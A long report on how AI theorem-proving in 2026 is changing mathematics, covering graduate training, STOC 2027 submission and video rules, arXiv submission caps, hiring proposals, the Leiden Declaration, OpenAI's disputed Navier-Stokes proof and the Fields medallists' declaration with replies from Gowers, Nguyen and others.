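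Etingof and Gerovitch hope that changes in hiring will solve the problem, with committees relying on talks, interviews and long conversations. But they say that a theorem proved with heavy AI help should count the same as one proved without it. This protects students from stigma for using AI but gives no credit to those who worked unaided, who would benefit only if their extra understanding showed in conversation and the committee took the time to notice it. Koberda warns that taste and judgement are harder to see than a list of theorems, so senior mathematicians could use them as an excuse to favour their own students. He wants several independent evaluators and, where possible, transparent standards.

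No one seems to have tested any of these proposals on doctoral students. The school and university trials offer some support for giving hints instead of answers, but their results conflict on whether learners should always struggle alone first. Koberda says working out how to avoid premature offloading will probably take empirical evidence and many years of experience.

A proper comparison of two sets of rules would be difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in students' later performance, researchers would need about 64 students under each set, or 128 in all. A department that admits 20 a year would take more than six years to enroll that many, so several departments would have to take part. They would also have to persuade students to follow randomly assigned rules. The models would keep changing during the study, and Etingof expects his own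 advice to go out of date "in no time".

Changes to exams would be easier to study. A department could include Glickenstein's judgement questions in its next qualifying exam and compare each student's marks on them with their marks on the ordinary proofs. If the same students scored highest on both, the new questions would add little information. If some students could prove the standard theorems but couldn't spot a false statement, their supervisors would know what to work on next.

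## New rules for publishing and hiring

A department can change its own exams, but hiring committees elsewhere judge its graduates largely by their papers. In the second half of 2026, a major conference and the main preprint server changed their rules on submissions, and some professors proposed new rules for hiring. They were all responding to the fact that a good proof no longer shows that its author could have found it without AI.

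### What a paper used to show

In early summer 2026, Ronnie Cheng finished a paper on matroids. Before releasing it, Cheng gave the same problem to Danus, an AI system that proves theorems and writes papers. Without access to Cheng's work, Danus found an equivalent proof and wrote its own paper. A committee given both manuscripts would have had trouble telling which came from a trained specialist.

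Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, treats this experiment as the start of a crisis and argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics. Mathematicians are invited to speak about whatever they proved last, however important it was, and graduate students mostly choose their own topics. Weinreich concludes from this that the profession values solving problems more than the solutions. In Weinreich's view, a paper certifies that its author has practised mathematics in its deepest form and completely understands one piece of it. If an AI does the work, the author can get that certification without the practice or the understanding.

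A made-up example shows how much this could weaken a strong paper as evidence of skill. Suppose half the applicants for a job can prove hard theorems unaided, and 90% of them have a strong paper, compared with 5% of the other applicants. Then about 95% of the applicants with a strong paper have the skill. If AI raises the 5% to 60%, the share of applicants with a strong paper who have the skill falls to 60%, even though the papers are as good as before.

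Papers were an imperfect measure of a researcher's work even before generative AI. Fortnow (2026), a complexity theorist and former department chair, points out in *How Will We Judge?* that papers in theoretical computer science list their authors alphabetically, so committees already struggled to work out who had done what. He also repeats an old saying that deans can't read but can count. Because their papers were counted, researchers split their work into the smallest papers that a conference would accept.

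Tao has suggested giving the first person to produce a proof less of the prestige, and the people who verify and digest it more. Weinreich doubts that this would help, because AI can write the explanation too. When Tao posted an explanation of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, he disclosed that he was reporting ideas an AI had generated. Weinreich compares such work to a trick in which a chess novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of a win and a loss, or two draws, but has only passed moves between the grandmasters.

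The trick stops working if somebody asks the novice to explain a move. Several of the new rules rely on the same idea.

### STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field whose papers are mostly theorems and proofs. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. After long debate, the 99-member programme committee voted to adopt new rules, which it calls experiments.

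The STOC committee was worried about the number of submissions as well as understanding. STOC had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, then rose by 50% and 66% for their 2027 editions. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. After the deadline on 2 November, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers. With three reviews per paper, each committee member would have about 50 reviews, unless they pass some to outside reviewers.

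No author may appear on more than five submissions. The committee wants few enough papers to discuss each one properly, but five per author is a generous limit. Five consecutive entries near the top of the list share an author, which the rules allow and which is not evidence of how the papers were written. A group can get around the limit by dividing up the authorship. Three people with fifteen manuscripts can submit them all if each signs five, though each gives up credit for the other ten.

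Submissions also carry their authors' names, so that people are accountable for their work and the committee can find reviewers without conflicts of interest. Reviewers can use the names to check whether an author has worked on the subject before, but someone who doesn't understand their own paper could hide this by recruiting a well-known co-author. Even when nobody is cheating, a reviewer who is short of time may trust a famous author's difficult proof and doubt a student's.

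The organizers post every submission publicly. They hope this will discourage authors from sending in unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers put a paper into an LLM without breaking confidentiality. It also records who had a result first, which should reassure young researchers who fear being scooped. But public posting also shows everyone what to work on next. Weinreich says that tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week of the Jacobian counterexample, many of them written with a lot of help from AI.

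The most direct test of understanding is a video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on screen and explain the paper for 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to help with the slides and editing, but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering its technical merits. The organizers treat a paper as withdrawn if its video did not arrive by 16 November, so fewer than 1,665 papers may have gone to review.

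An author could rehearse a script written by an AI. The committee worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions, but a recording gives viewers no chance to ask any. Only one author has to appear, so a paper with five authors needs just one who understands it.

Authors could also use the two weeks after the paper deadline to have an AI teach them their own paper. If they learned it, the rule did some good, because the conference will have a speaker who can explain the result. But a video, like an oral exam, can't show that the speaker could have found the proof.

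Finally, authors and reviewers may all use LLMs. STOC's *Experimental Program* for 2026 had already offered authors feedback on their drafts from a tool based on Google's Gemini. In 2027 authors must disclose any substantial use, but not grammar corrections. The committee suggests that every paper include a paragraph on AI, even if the authors used none. De Bie would have found this helpful, since more than half of his papers had no statement. But disclosure depends on honesty, and Fortnow expects that once committees use these statements to judge people, authors will word them carefully, "maybe in a misleading way or worse".

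STOC's call for papers also gives substantial weight to clear writing, and the committee may reject a paper without a full review if its main ideas are hard to find. This should help readers, but it is a weak test of the author because an LLM can help with the writing as well as the proof.

### Preprints and referees

Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a free preprint server that covers many sciences, before a journal accepts them. Monthly submissions to the server rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. In the most affected parts of mathematics, including combinatorics and metric geometry, monthly submissions have almost doubled since 2025, according to *Dear conferences,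 journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026). Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, doesn't know how much of the increase is poor work and how much is good work done faster, but argues that referees will be overwhelmed either way.

The server still allows authors to use AI as a tool. On 1 October it introduced a submission cap for everyone, which Boboris calls a stopgap. According to Avasthi (2026), each submitter may send in up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three active at a time, and rejected papers count towards the total.

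Submissions kept rising. The server received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This isn't surprising, because 21,000 people posting two papers each would reach that total. The cap stops only unusually prolific submitters, and co-authors can presumably take turns submitting.

The preprint server's cap of two papers a month conflicted with STOC's call for papers, which required authors to post every submission there before the deadline. Someone who finished five papers in October could have posted two that month and two more in the first days of November, but not the fifth. In the end, STOC's organizers posted the papers themselves.

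Avasthi objects that the pace of science now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. But moderators were already short of time before the cap. Without it, they would have to check each paper less carefully or make authors wait. The objection is also weaker in mathematics than in a field where people might die because a result was delayed, since mathematicians already couldn't keep up with what their colleagues wrote.

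Weinreich says that many good papers have never been cited and that journal editors often struggle to find even one referee for excellent work. If journals need two reports on each paper, a mathematician who used to write two papers a year and now writes six with AI needs twelve reports from colleagues instead of four. If this person still writes only four reports a year for others, somebody else has to write the other eight.

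AI companies add to this work without going through journals. In autumn 2026 Caltech planned a "Mathathon", where participants would work on open problems using $2 million in AI credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, mathematicians complain that they have to verify, explain and sometimes discredit the results companies announce, without pay or recognition. Limits on submissions don't address this problem, because a company can publish on its own website.

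Referees can use AI too, and Weinreich expects AI companies to offer machine refereeing as the solution. Even if machines checked every proof, somebody would still have to judge whether the theorem was worth publishing and whether anyone could learn from the paper.

Publishers in computing are mostly choosing disclosure over prohibition. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose theory group sponsors STOC, lets authors use generative AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility, but it doesn't accept an AI as an author. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain that ACM's conference on fairness and accountability in computing prohibited LLM-generated text for 2026 but allows it with disclosure for 2027. Harlev also notes that TMLR, a machine-learning journal, has introduced yearly quotas for authors and put more emphasis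 on clear writing.

The Leiden Declaration includes recommendations on authorship in mathematics, but the field's more radical ideas are still proposals. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Tasmin Chu has called for "new and separate journals" for machine mathematics. Harvard CMSA's October summit left the topic of publication to a later meeting, but its report welcomes repositories for AI-generated results. People with very different views of AI may therefore end up supporting separate places for its output. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, imagines a machine that measures mathematical progress, while papers serve mainly to help people understand.

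Weinreich proposes that journals certify understanding directly. Anyone who showed an authoritative understanding of a paper could claim co-ownership of it, even after publication, so some papers might have hundreds of co-owners. This would reward a student for spending a year mastering someone else's theorem, which the present system hardly does. It would also take an immense amount of time, as Weinreich admits, because explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course. If 50 people each sought to qualify by giving a 40-hour course, somebody would have to listen for 2,000 hours. Weinreich thinks mathematicians will have the time if they no longer write papers.

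### Three papers and a chalk talk

Fortnow's post shares two hiring guidelines from a group of theory faculty. First, committees should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. Second, they should examine the candidate's understanding of these works more thoroughly than they used to, which they could do in interviews with more mathematical substance or in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard. Fortnow mildly endorses this advice and asks why it took AI for the field to put quality over quantity.

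The July 2026 cutoff favors people who are already established. A postdoc with eight papers from before then can present eleven works, while a student who began in 2025 may have only three to present. The date is also somewhat arbitrary, because GPT-5 had supplied both key ideas in Dobriban's paper by October 2025.

Judging candidates on three papers is already common in Europe, though far from universal, according to Sophie Huiberts in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*. Every hiring committee she has sat on did this, but it was the practice for only one or two of the jobs she applied for. The German and Dutch research funders also look at only a few publications. Huiberts publishes about one paper a year and says she has never worried about pressure to publish more.

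She argues that if only three papers count, a new one helps a candidate only if it is better than their third-best so far. A quick paper written with ChatGPT to claim a result first would waste one of the three slots, and the committee would actually read it.

The limit discourages weak papers, but AI can also produce strong ones. Suppose one in ten AI-assisted attempts on open problems leads to an outstanding theorem. A candidate who makes 30 attempts can expect three, enough to fill every slot, while a candidate who makes six will more likely than not have none. The limit therefore still rewards making many attempts, even though it removes the reward for publishing the failures. The guidelines need their second part because only questions about the three theorems would show whether the candidate understands them.

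Harvard CMSA's report recommends that committees place less value on being first to prove something, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. It would also have them credit independent proofs and partial progress that an AI result has overtaken, which matters to the students whose papers OpenAI "killed". The report suggests that applications could include explanatory videos or evidence of writing for different audiences, and that departments could, for now, accept research statements that don't mention future plans. It doesn't explain this last suggestion, but the change would spare applicants from showing their best unsolved problems to committee members who could use AI to work on them.

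Harlev wants committees to announce their criteria immediately, even if they disagree with one another, because candidates are already choosing how to spend their time. Harlev used AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory, then spent three weeks with an adviser refining the proof until the main idea was clear, and partway through began to worry that someone else would publish first. Under the usual criteria, those three weeks were a risk with almost no reward, although Harlev probably learned the most about the proof during them.

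Weinreich would go further and have departments reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. That would encourage students to keep practising unaided, but it would also encourage them to lie about using AI, which committees can't reliably detect. A test of understanding is easier to enforce because it doesn't matter how the candidate came to understand the theorem.

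### Time and good speakers

The 1,665 STOC videos run 25 minutes each. Watching them all once would take almost 700 hours, and making them takes longer. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) says she spent half a week on her video for an earlier edition because she wanted it to be worth watching. The 2027 committee doesn't ask for polish and accepts Zoom recordings. Even at one working day each, the videos would take authors more than six years of work in total.

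Time is a worse problem for hiring committees. If 200 people apply for a post and each sends three papers, no committee will read all 600 properly. When Fortnow chaired a department, candidates had to upload only one paper, and Fortnow isn't sure that someone always read it. Committees will therefore choose perhaps five or six finalists much as before, from publication lists and letters, and question only those finalists closely. The letters are getting less useful. Computer scientists tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying, and many letters now seem to be AI-generated.

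Fortnow raises the possibility of using AI for this first stage. It would read the papers more thoroughly than committees do, especially papers by candidates from less familiar universities, and it could interview candidates about their work. Fortnow suspects that departments would be uneasy about this.

Spoken tests favour people who speak well, as Koberda warned about oral exams, and at STOC a nervous student could have a paper rejected because of a poor talk. The organizers ignore production quality and consider requests for exceptions, which helps a little. A chalk talk is fairer than a recording in this respect, because a questioner can wait for a hesitant answer or ask again, and a fluent speaker who has memorized an AI's summary has to answer questions without a script. But a chalk talk needs several experts in a room for an hour, so nobody could hold one for each of 1,665 papers.

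Such tests could still protect skill, mainly by changing how students prepare. A student who expects an hour of questions about a proof has a reason to work through it, even if an AI wrote it. But none of the rules gives students much reason to try to find the proof themselves first.

These rules will not affect all candidates equally. *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), on Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reports that hiring in theoretical computer science is concentrated at universities with healthy finances, while many others have reduced or frozen hiring. A company could wait to see how AI affects research before hiring, but Fortnow notes that academic departments tend to fill a post while they have it, because it may be gone the next year.

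## Two declarations by mathematicians and the replies to them

In 2026 mathematicians issued two declarations that were partly about companies that announce theorems on their own websites. Conferences can reject papers and departments can question candidates, but they have no power over such companies. A working group published the Leiden Declaration on 2 June, after eight months of drafting and consultation. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, probably the best-known prize in mathematics, published theirs on 11 September, after about a week of discussion.

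### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 people from 10 countries met at the Lorentz Center, a venue for scientific workshops at Leiden University, to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Sixteen people then wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany et al., 2026), and many other mathematicians commented on an early draft.

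One of the sixteen, Michael Harris of Columbia University, published the announcement in his newsletter, *Silicon Reckoner*. The announcement explains the need for a declaration by listing questions that mathematicians already face: who is responsible if an AI-generated proof is wrong, who gets the credit if it is right, and how anyone can tell whether it is new or a clever rewording of somebody else's work.

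The working group lists five threats. AI produces plausible but faulty proofs, which put referees under pressure. Models reuse published work without citing it, and developers have trained them on papers in breach of copyright or under licences written without this use in mind. Jobs and grants may start to favour people who use AI and problems that suit it, at the expense of anyone who lacks access to the tools or refuses to use them. Companies publicize results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper that experts could evaluate. Mathematicians may lose control over which questions are pursued in their subject.

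A proof assistant doesn't fully remove the first threat, because somebody still has to translate the theorem into its language correctly. Fermat's last theorem implies that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a careless translation that allows any natural numbers would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI could then disprove the mistranslated statement in one line, and Lean would accept the proof even though Fermat's theorem is true.

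The text describes AI as of May 2026, which may be why the list starts with faulty proofs. By September the medallists were much more worried about correct proofs than faulty ones.

The group mentions students and early-career researchers in only one sentence, saying that the threats often affect them disproportionately and so endanger the long-term future of mathematics. It doesn't explain how, though some of the reasons are easy to guess. A student is less likely than a professor to have paid access to the best model and more likely to need the job that goes to somebody who does. None of the recommendations is about how to train students. The group warns that automation could permanently destroy broader understanding of the field, a loss of collective expertise, but not that individual mathematicians will get worse at mathematics or that learners will fail to become good at it.

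### What the working group asks for

Eleven of the recommendations are for individual mathematicians. They should disclose their tools in a separate section of each paper, take sole responsibility for correctness and citations, and never credit an AI system. Because AI is bad at attribution, they should search for the sources it failed to cite and say so in the paper if they can't find them. They should also consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would be adequate, even if using it delays the result, and withdraw from harmful work if necessary.

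Another eight recommendations are for mathematical organizations and non-profit funders. The group wants them to set rules on authorship and refereeing, insist on peer-reviewed publication, and support research laboratories that don't depend on industry. It suggests that organizations could require a human description of the central arguments in an automated proof. It also wants them to give legal help to mathematicians who negotiate with companies. Math Inc.'s dispute with the sphere-packing team shows why this might be useful.

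Governments get four requests: strengthen authors' legal rights, consult experts before believing press releases, regulate the AI industry, and pay for public computing.

The group offers no such list for companies because, it explains, mathematicians have some standing with universities and governments but no comparable role in corporate decisions. It asks only that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another, and that employees and contributors be free to speak openly about corporate policies. In practice, this is mostly a request to the mathematicians who work with the companies.

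Mathematicians have some influence because of how companies train models. When a model attempts a proof in Lean, Lean checks the proof automatically, and the result is used to train the model. No human has to grade the proofs, so this can be repeated millions of times. Developers hope that this skill will carry over to reasoning in general. A mathematician who adds theorems to a formal library may therefore be helping to build general-purpose models, some of which companies sell for uses such as warfare and mass surveillance. The group acknowledges that many contributors never expected this.

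The declaration is moderate about AI itself. Leiden University (2026) stresses that the declaration doesn't call for a ban, and that researchers already use AI to write papers, generate proofs and help with peer review. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), which runs the congress where the Fields Medals are awarded, endorsed it at once. Its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, announced the endorsement in a circular (Sorger, 2026). He did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Ilka Agricola, who chairs the IMU's publishing committee, praises AI as a research assistant for people who use it honestly and competently, but calls most of what is happening "a total mess where science itself is under attack".

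More than 130 people had signed by the time of publication, and 2,616 had by 19 June. But more than half of the papers in De Bie's September count had no AI statement, three months after the working group had asked for one in every paper. Some of those authors may have used no AI and seen no reason to say so.

### The Navier-Stokes dispute

The working group had warned about attribution and press releases, and examples soon followed. On 1 August, OpenAI released ten results with a paper of nearly 250 pages. Experts went through the paper within days and, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Tasmin Chu complains that press accounts of the non-sofic group also played down the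 work of Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, on which the proof relies heavily.

The dispute in September was about whether OpenAI had beaten two mathematicians to a result by following a research direction it had learned about from them. If it had, that would be harder to correct than a missing citation.

A solution of the Navier-Stokes equations blows up if the fluid's speed becomes infinite after a finite time, which can't happen in nature. A much simpler equation shows how this can happen mathematically. If a quantity starts at 1 and its rate of growth per second always equals its square, it reaches 2 after half a second, 10 after nine tenths of a second, and infinity after one second. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, works against such growth. The Euler equations leave viscosity out, so mathematicians saw a blow-up there as a step towards one in the Navier-Stokes equations.

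Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a promising approach known as forcing. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was working on the Euler equations with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later. On the evening of 7 September, Buckmaster announced that he and Alpöge had made the Euler equations blow up. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster also published a statement alleging that OpenAI had heard of their progress the previous week and adopted their method to solve the full Navier-Stokes problem.

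OpenAI announced its solution the next day on a call with reporters and said that Lean had certified the proof. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, points out that only the mathematicians on the other side of the dispute had published formal proofs.

Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI said it began work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the million-dollar Millennium problems had been solved. It used roughly 10,000 AI agents at a cost of "millions of dollars". The computing for all ten August results had cost about $2,000.

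Buckmaster said private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, might have played a part. He also alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. OpenAI denied the allegations, and Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof."

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had started its attempt because it heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was curious whether its own could too. So the rumour influenced OpenAI's decision to spend millions of dollars, whatever else the company knew.

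The similarity of the methods is less informative, because both could have come from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, and Bubeck said the same of the Euler problem, which OpenAI's model had also solved. But Howlett reports that the Navier-Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

OpenAI said that it had not accessed the two mathematicians' specific user data while working on the proof. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had "helped improve our models". OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, but people with personal accounts have to opt out. A mathematician who discusses an unfinished proof with ChatGPT on a personal account may therefore help train a model that is later used to compete with them, and would have almost no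 way to find out.

Respondents to the MIT survey later described similar fears about colleagues who might give a half-finished idea to an LLM. Mills points out that here the company that supplies researchers with tools can also compete with them, using far greater resources.

### The medallists' argument

The 25 medallists published their declaration three days after OpenAI's announcement. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, gives the full text and regrets that there was no time to consult people as the Leiden group had done. The declaration mentions neither OpenAI nor the Navier-Stokes equations. Its signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who won his medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won his in July 2026.

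Tao signed even though he had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports that he called the video "that infamous advertisement" on his blog that week. Tao wrote that the situation had become much worse, and that companies were increasingly racing to build powerful autonomous AI whether or not it had any value to society.

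Like Tao in his congress essay, the medallists argue that solving problems used to be a good proxy for conceptual understanding, which they consider the primary goal. The solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new insights and methods for other mathematicians to digest.

Similarly, supervisors often suggest a problem mainly because a student will develop skills by working on it. In both cases, the solution used to come with something more valuable, but AI can now produce the solution without it.

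The medallists also say that the companies, which use mathematical problems as benchmarks for their models, often rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly, isolating the new ideas or citing earlier work. Mathematicians have to do this afterwards if the ideas are to survive. They warn that if nobody is willing, ideas will stop passing from one mathematician to the next. They fear that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

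Even correct answers could do this if they arrive too fast for specialists to keep up. If the specialists in a field could digest two major results a year and companies published ten, the backlog would grow by eight a year. Answers could also reduce motivation, because a student may not want to spend three years on a question that a company could settle next week. The medallists give no evidence for either effect, but most respondents to the MIT survey did report feeling less motivated.

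The declaration combines complaints about what companies do with a warning about skill and understanding, and these would need different remedies. If OpenAI had waited a year, credited everyone and published a clear paper on the Navier-Stokes equations, students could still have had an LLM solve their first research problem. OpenAI could also still race mathematicians to their results even if every student gave up AI. Beginners learn on small problems, and their training is at risk because anyone can buy a model that solves those problems. A company could sell such a model without ever attempting a famous problem.

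The medallists' warning about skill mainly concerns learners and the field as a whole, and they don't claim that experts like themselves will forget how to prove things. They are probably right to focus on learners, because the trials with programmers and school students found that people can fail to learn when AI does the work. Those trials don't show that the exchange of ideas between professional mathematicians will break down.

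They also ask for less than the Leiden group did. They want mathematicians, companies and society to address the issues urgently but recommend no particular rule, which may have made the declaration easier to sign. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September, an average of over 1,400 a day, while the Leiden Declaration gained about 150 a day in its first 17 days. Unlike the Leiden Declaration, though, it had the support of 25 medallists and came out in a week when a Millennium problem was in the news.

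### Replies about understanding and skill

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, didn't sign. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers 2026) begins with a story that supports the medallists. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's last theorem, starting with cubes. He simplified the problem by asking only whether the difference between two successive cubes could be a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He tried higher powers and found that if you start with nth powers and keep taking differences, the differences eventually all equal n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which is 6 for cubes and 24 for fourth powers.

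None of this helped Gowers with Fermat, but when he later met difference sequences, he understood them much better for having discovered them himself. He warns that he is partly reconstructing a memory from half a century ago. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Gans (2026) makes a related comparison with library shelves, where people looking for one book often found a more useful one next to it. Online search took them straight to what they wanted, and they stopped browsing. An 11-year-old who asked an LLM about Fermat's last theorem today would get a good answer and might never take a difference of differences.

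Gowers accepts that people learn from problems they can't solve, but he objects to the medallists' claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay written 25 years earlier, he described a spectrum of mathematicians. Those at one end want above all to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do that. Those at the other end want above all to understand, and value problems because they lead to understanding. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along this spectrum. He worries that the declaration could be read to mean that many of them, himself included, have the wrong temperament.

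This disagreement affects how serious the loss is and for whom. A mathematician who mainly wants to understand fluids may get what they wanted by studying OpenAI's proof, but one who wanted to solve the problem has lost that goal. *Mathematicians need to act* quotes Jacob Tsimerman, whose attitude Gowers describes as very similar to his own, as saying that many people who enjoy mathematics mainly through solving problems might not want to continue if that disappears. Better explanations of AI proofs would do little for these people, which may be one reason why so many respondents to the MIT survey rejected proof digestion as a career.

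Gowers's objection therefore doesn't make AI any less of a threat to mathematicians. He agrees with the signatories that mathematics is in crisis, and says he doesn't want to lead an opposing camp because he fears a bitter division. He also suspects that most signatories care more about the community's collective understanding than about what individuals understand. His thought experiment in July, about a literature that no living expert understands, also concerned collective understanding.

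He discloses that he has contacts at OpenAI, gets early access to some models and has free use of its Pro models, but has never been paid by the company. He also leads a group in Cambridge that tries to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. LLMs can now prove interesting theorems without any of the group's insights, which removes one of the main reasons for its work. He says this gives him, if anything, a reason to be against AI.

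Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". His reply appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has always changed. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation, and numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs came later. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects AI to continue this history of change.

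Nguyen adds that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. If it takes many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, this may usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding. People who believe that mathematical truths exist independently of us should welcome a machine that finds and confirms more of them. And if famous problems turn out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power, he thinks we have learned something about those problems.

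His historical examples are less reassuring than he suggests. People wrote the classification of finite simple groups, so somebody understood each part at some point, even if no one person can absorb it all. Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean may include long stretches that nobody has ever understood. A number theorist who uses a theorem from another field without digesting it can usually ask someone who has. Lean can guarantee that the theorem is true, but the number theorist can't ask it whether the method would work on a different problem.

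Nguyen also compares mathematics to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done by satellite. Nobody mourns the old methods. But sailors wanted to know their position, and they can get that from satellite navigation. The comparison works for an engineer who needs to know whether an equation can be trusted, but less well for a mathematician who wants to know why a fluid can blow up, because a certified "yes" doesn't explain why.

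Nguyen accepts the outcome the medallists predict for skill, on the grounds that technology has made many valuable skills obsolete before. He doesn't say how students would learn enough to join the village that interprets AI's proofs. He also doesn't address the complaints against companies over attribution and rushed announcements.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU Munich, wrote the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. Doğan completely agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but thinks mathematicians should look at their own institutions first. Postdocs are judged on publication lists, departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing output that these institutions have rewarded for decades. Doğan also thinks 25 Fields medallists wasted a great opportunity to push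 for a different system of rewards.

Judged by the text alone, this criticism is fair, since the medallists call problem solving a proxy but don't suggest another. A week later Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematical videos, tried to supply one in a guest post on Tao's blog, *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026). He proposes that mathematicians define "motivated explanation" and give new and compelling ones the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. He also thinks this would help outsiders see what mathematicians contribute, which matters if the public concludes that proof-generating machines have made mathematicians obsolete. Weinreich's objection to a similar idea of Tao's also applies here, namely that AI can write explanations too.

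### Replies about the companies

Doğan answers the complaint about misaligned goals with "Well, of course". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are giant corporations with commercial objectives, and nobody had much reason to expect those to match mathematicians' aims. Doğan finds it striking that several prominent mathematicians, above all Tao, had spent years encouraging colleagues to engage with AI, and says the declaration makes the community look "incredibly naïve".

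The companies didn't slow down afterwards. OpenAI released 722 papers 25 days after the declaration, which was much closer to mass production than anything the medallists had seen when they wrote it. The complaint isn't mistaken just because the companies were always likely to ignore it. Companies in other industries also have commercial objectives, and people use laws, contracts and bad publicity to get them to behave better.

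A group of mathematicians, including several leading figures, launched the Association for Human Mathematics in the same week as the declaration. They had been planning it since before the Navier-Stokes announcement. Naomi Sweeting, an assistant professor at MIT and an early signatory of the declaration, told Howlett that many people had come to see the relationship between mathematics and AI companies as "both harmful and short-sighted".

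Chu had already proposed a much stronger response in early August. *Mathematicians need to act* describes the Leiden Declaration as intelligent and unobjectionable but insufficient. The working group asks mathematicians to enter only partnerships that respect their values, but Chu wants them to have no partnerships with AI companies for now. Chu says they shouldn't take jobs or internships at these companies, check the companies' proofs, or accept free or subsidized subscriptions. Chu would allow careful use of LLMs if authors publish the chat logs, but thinks it is currently unethical to ask one to prove a new theorem.

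The main reason for this last rule is to prevent scooping. Chu was working on a result for which the strategy was clear, but carrying it out would take a person three to six months and about 70 pages. Chu estimates that a frontier model given the strategy might produce the same result for about $200. Chu admits to having no coherent moral theory of why it is acceptable to beat a colleague to a theorem by hand but not with an LLM. The low cost probably matters, since someone could spend $200 and scoop a student without knowing that the student exists.

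Chu accepts that refusing to use AI would slow mathematics down, but answers this objection with a comparison from Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University. Goh argues that a doctor who could diagnose twice as many patients, and more accurately, with AI ought to use it, but that a commissioned artist who could use it to finish a week's work in a day has no such duty. Goh and Chu think that most mathematicians are more like the artist, because a delay in their work harms nobody. Chu makes a possible exception for mathematics with direct applications, such as error-correcting codes for quantum computers.

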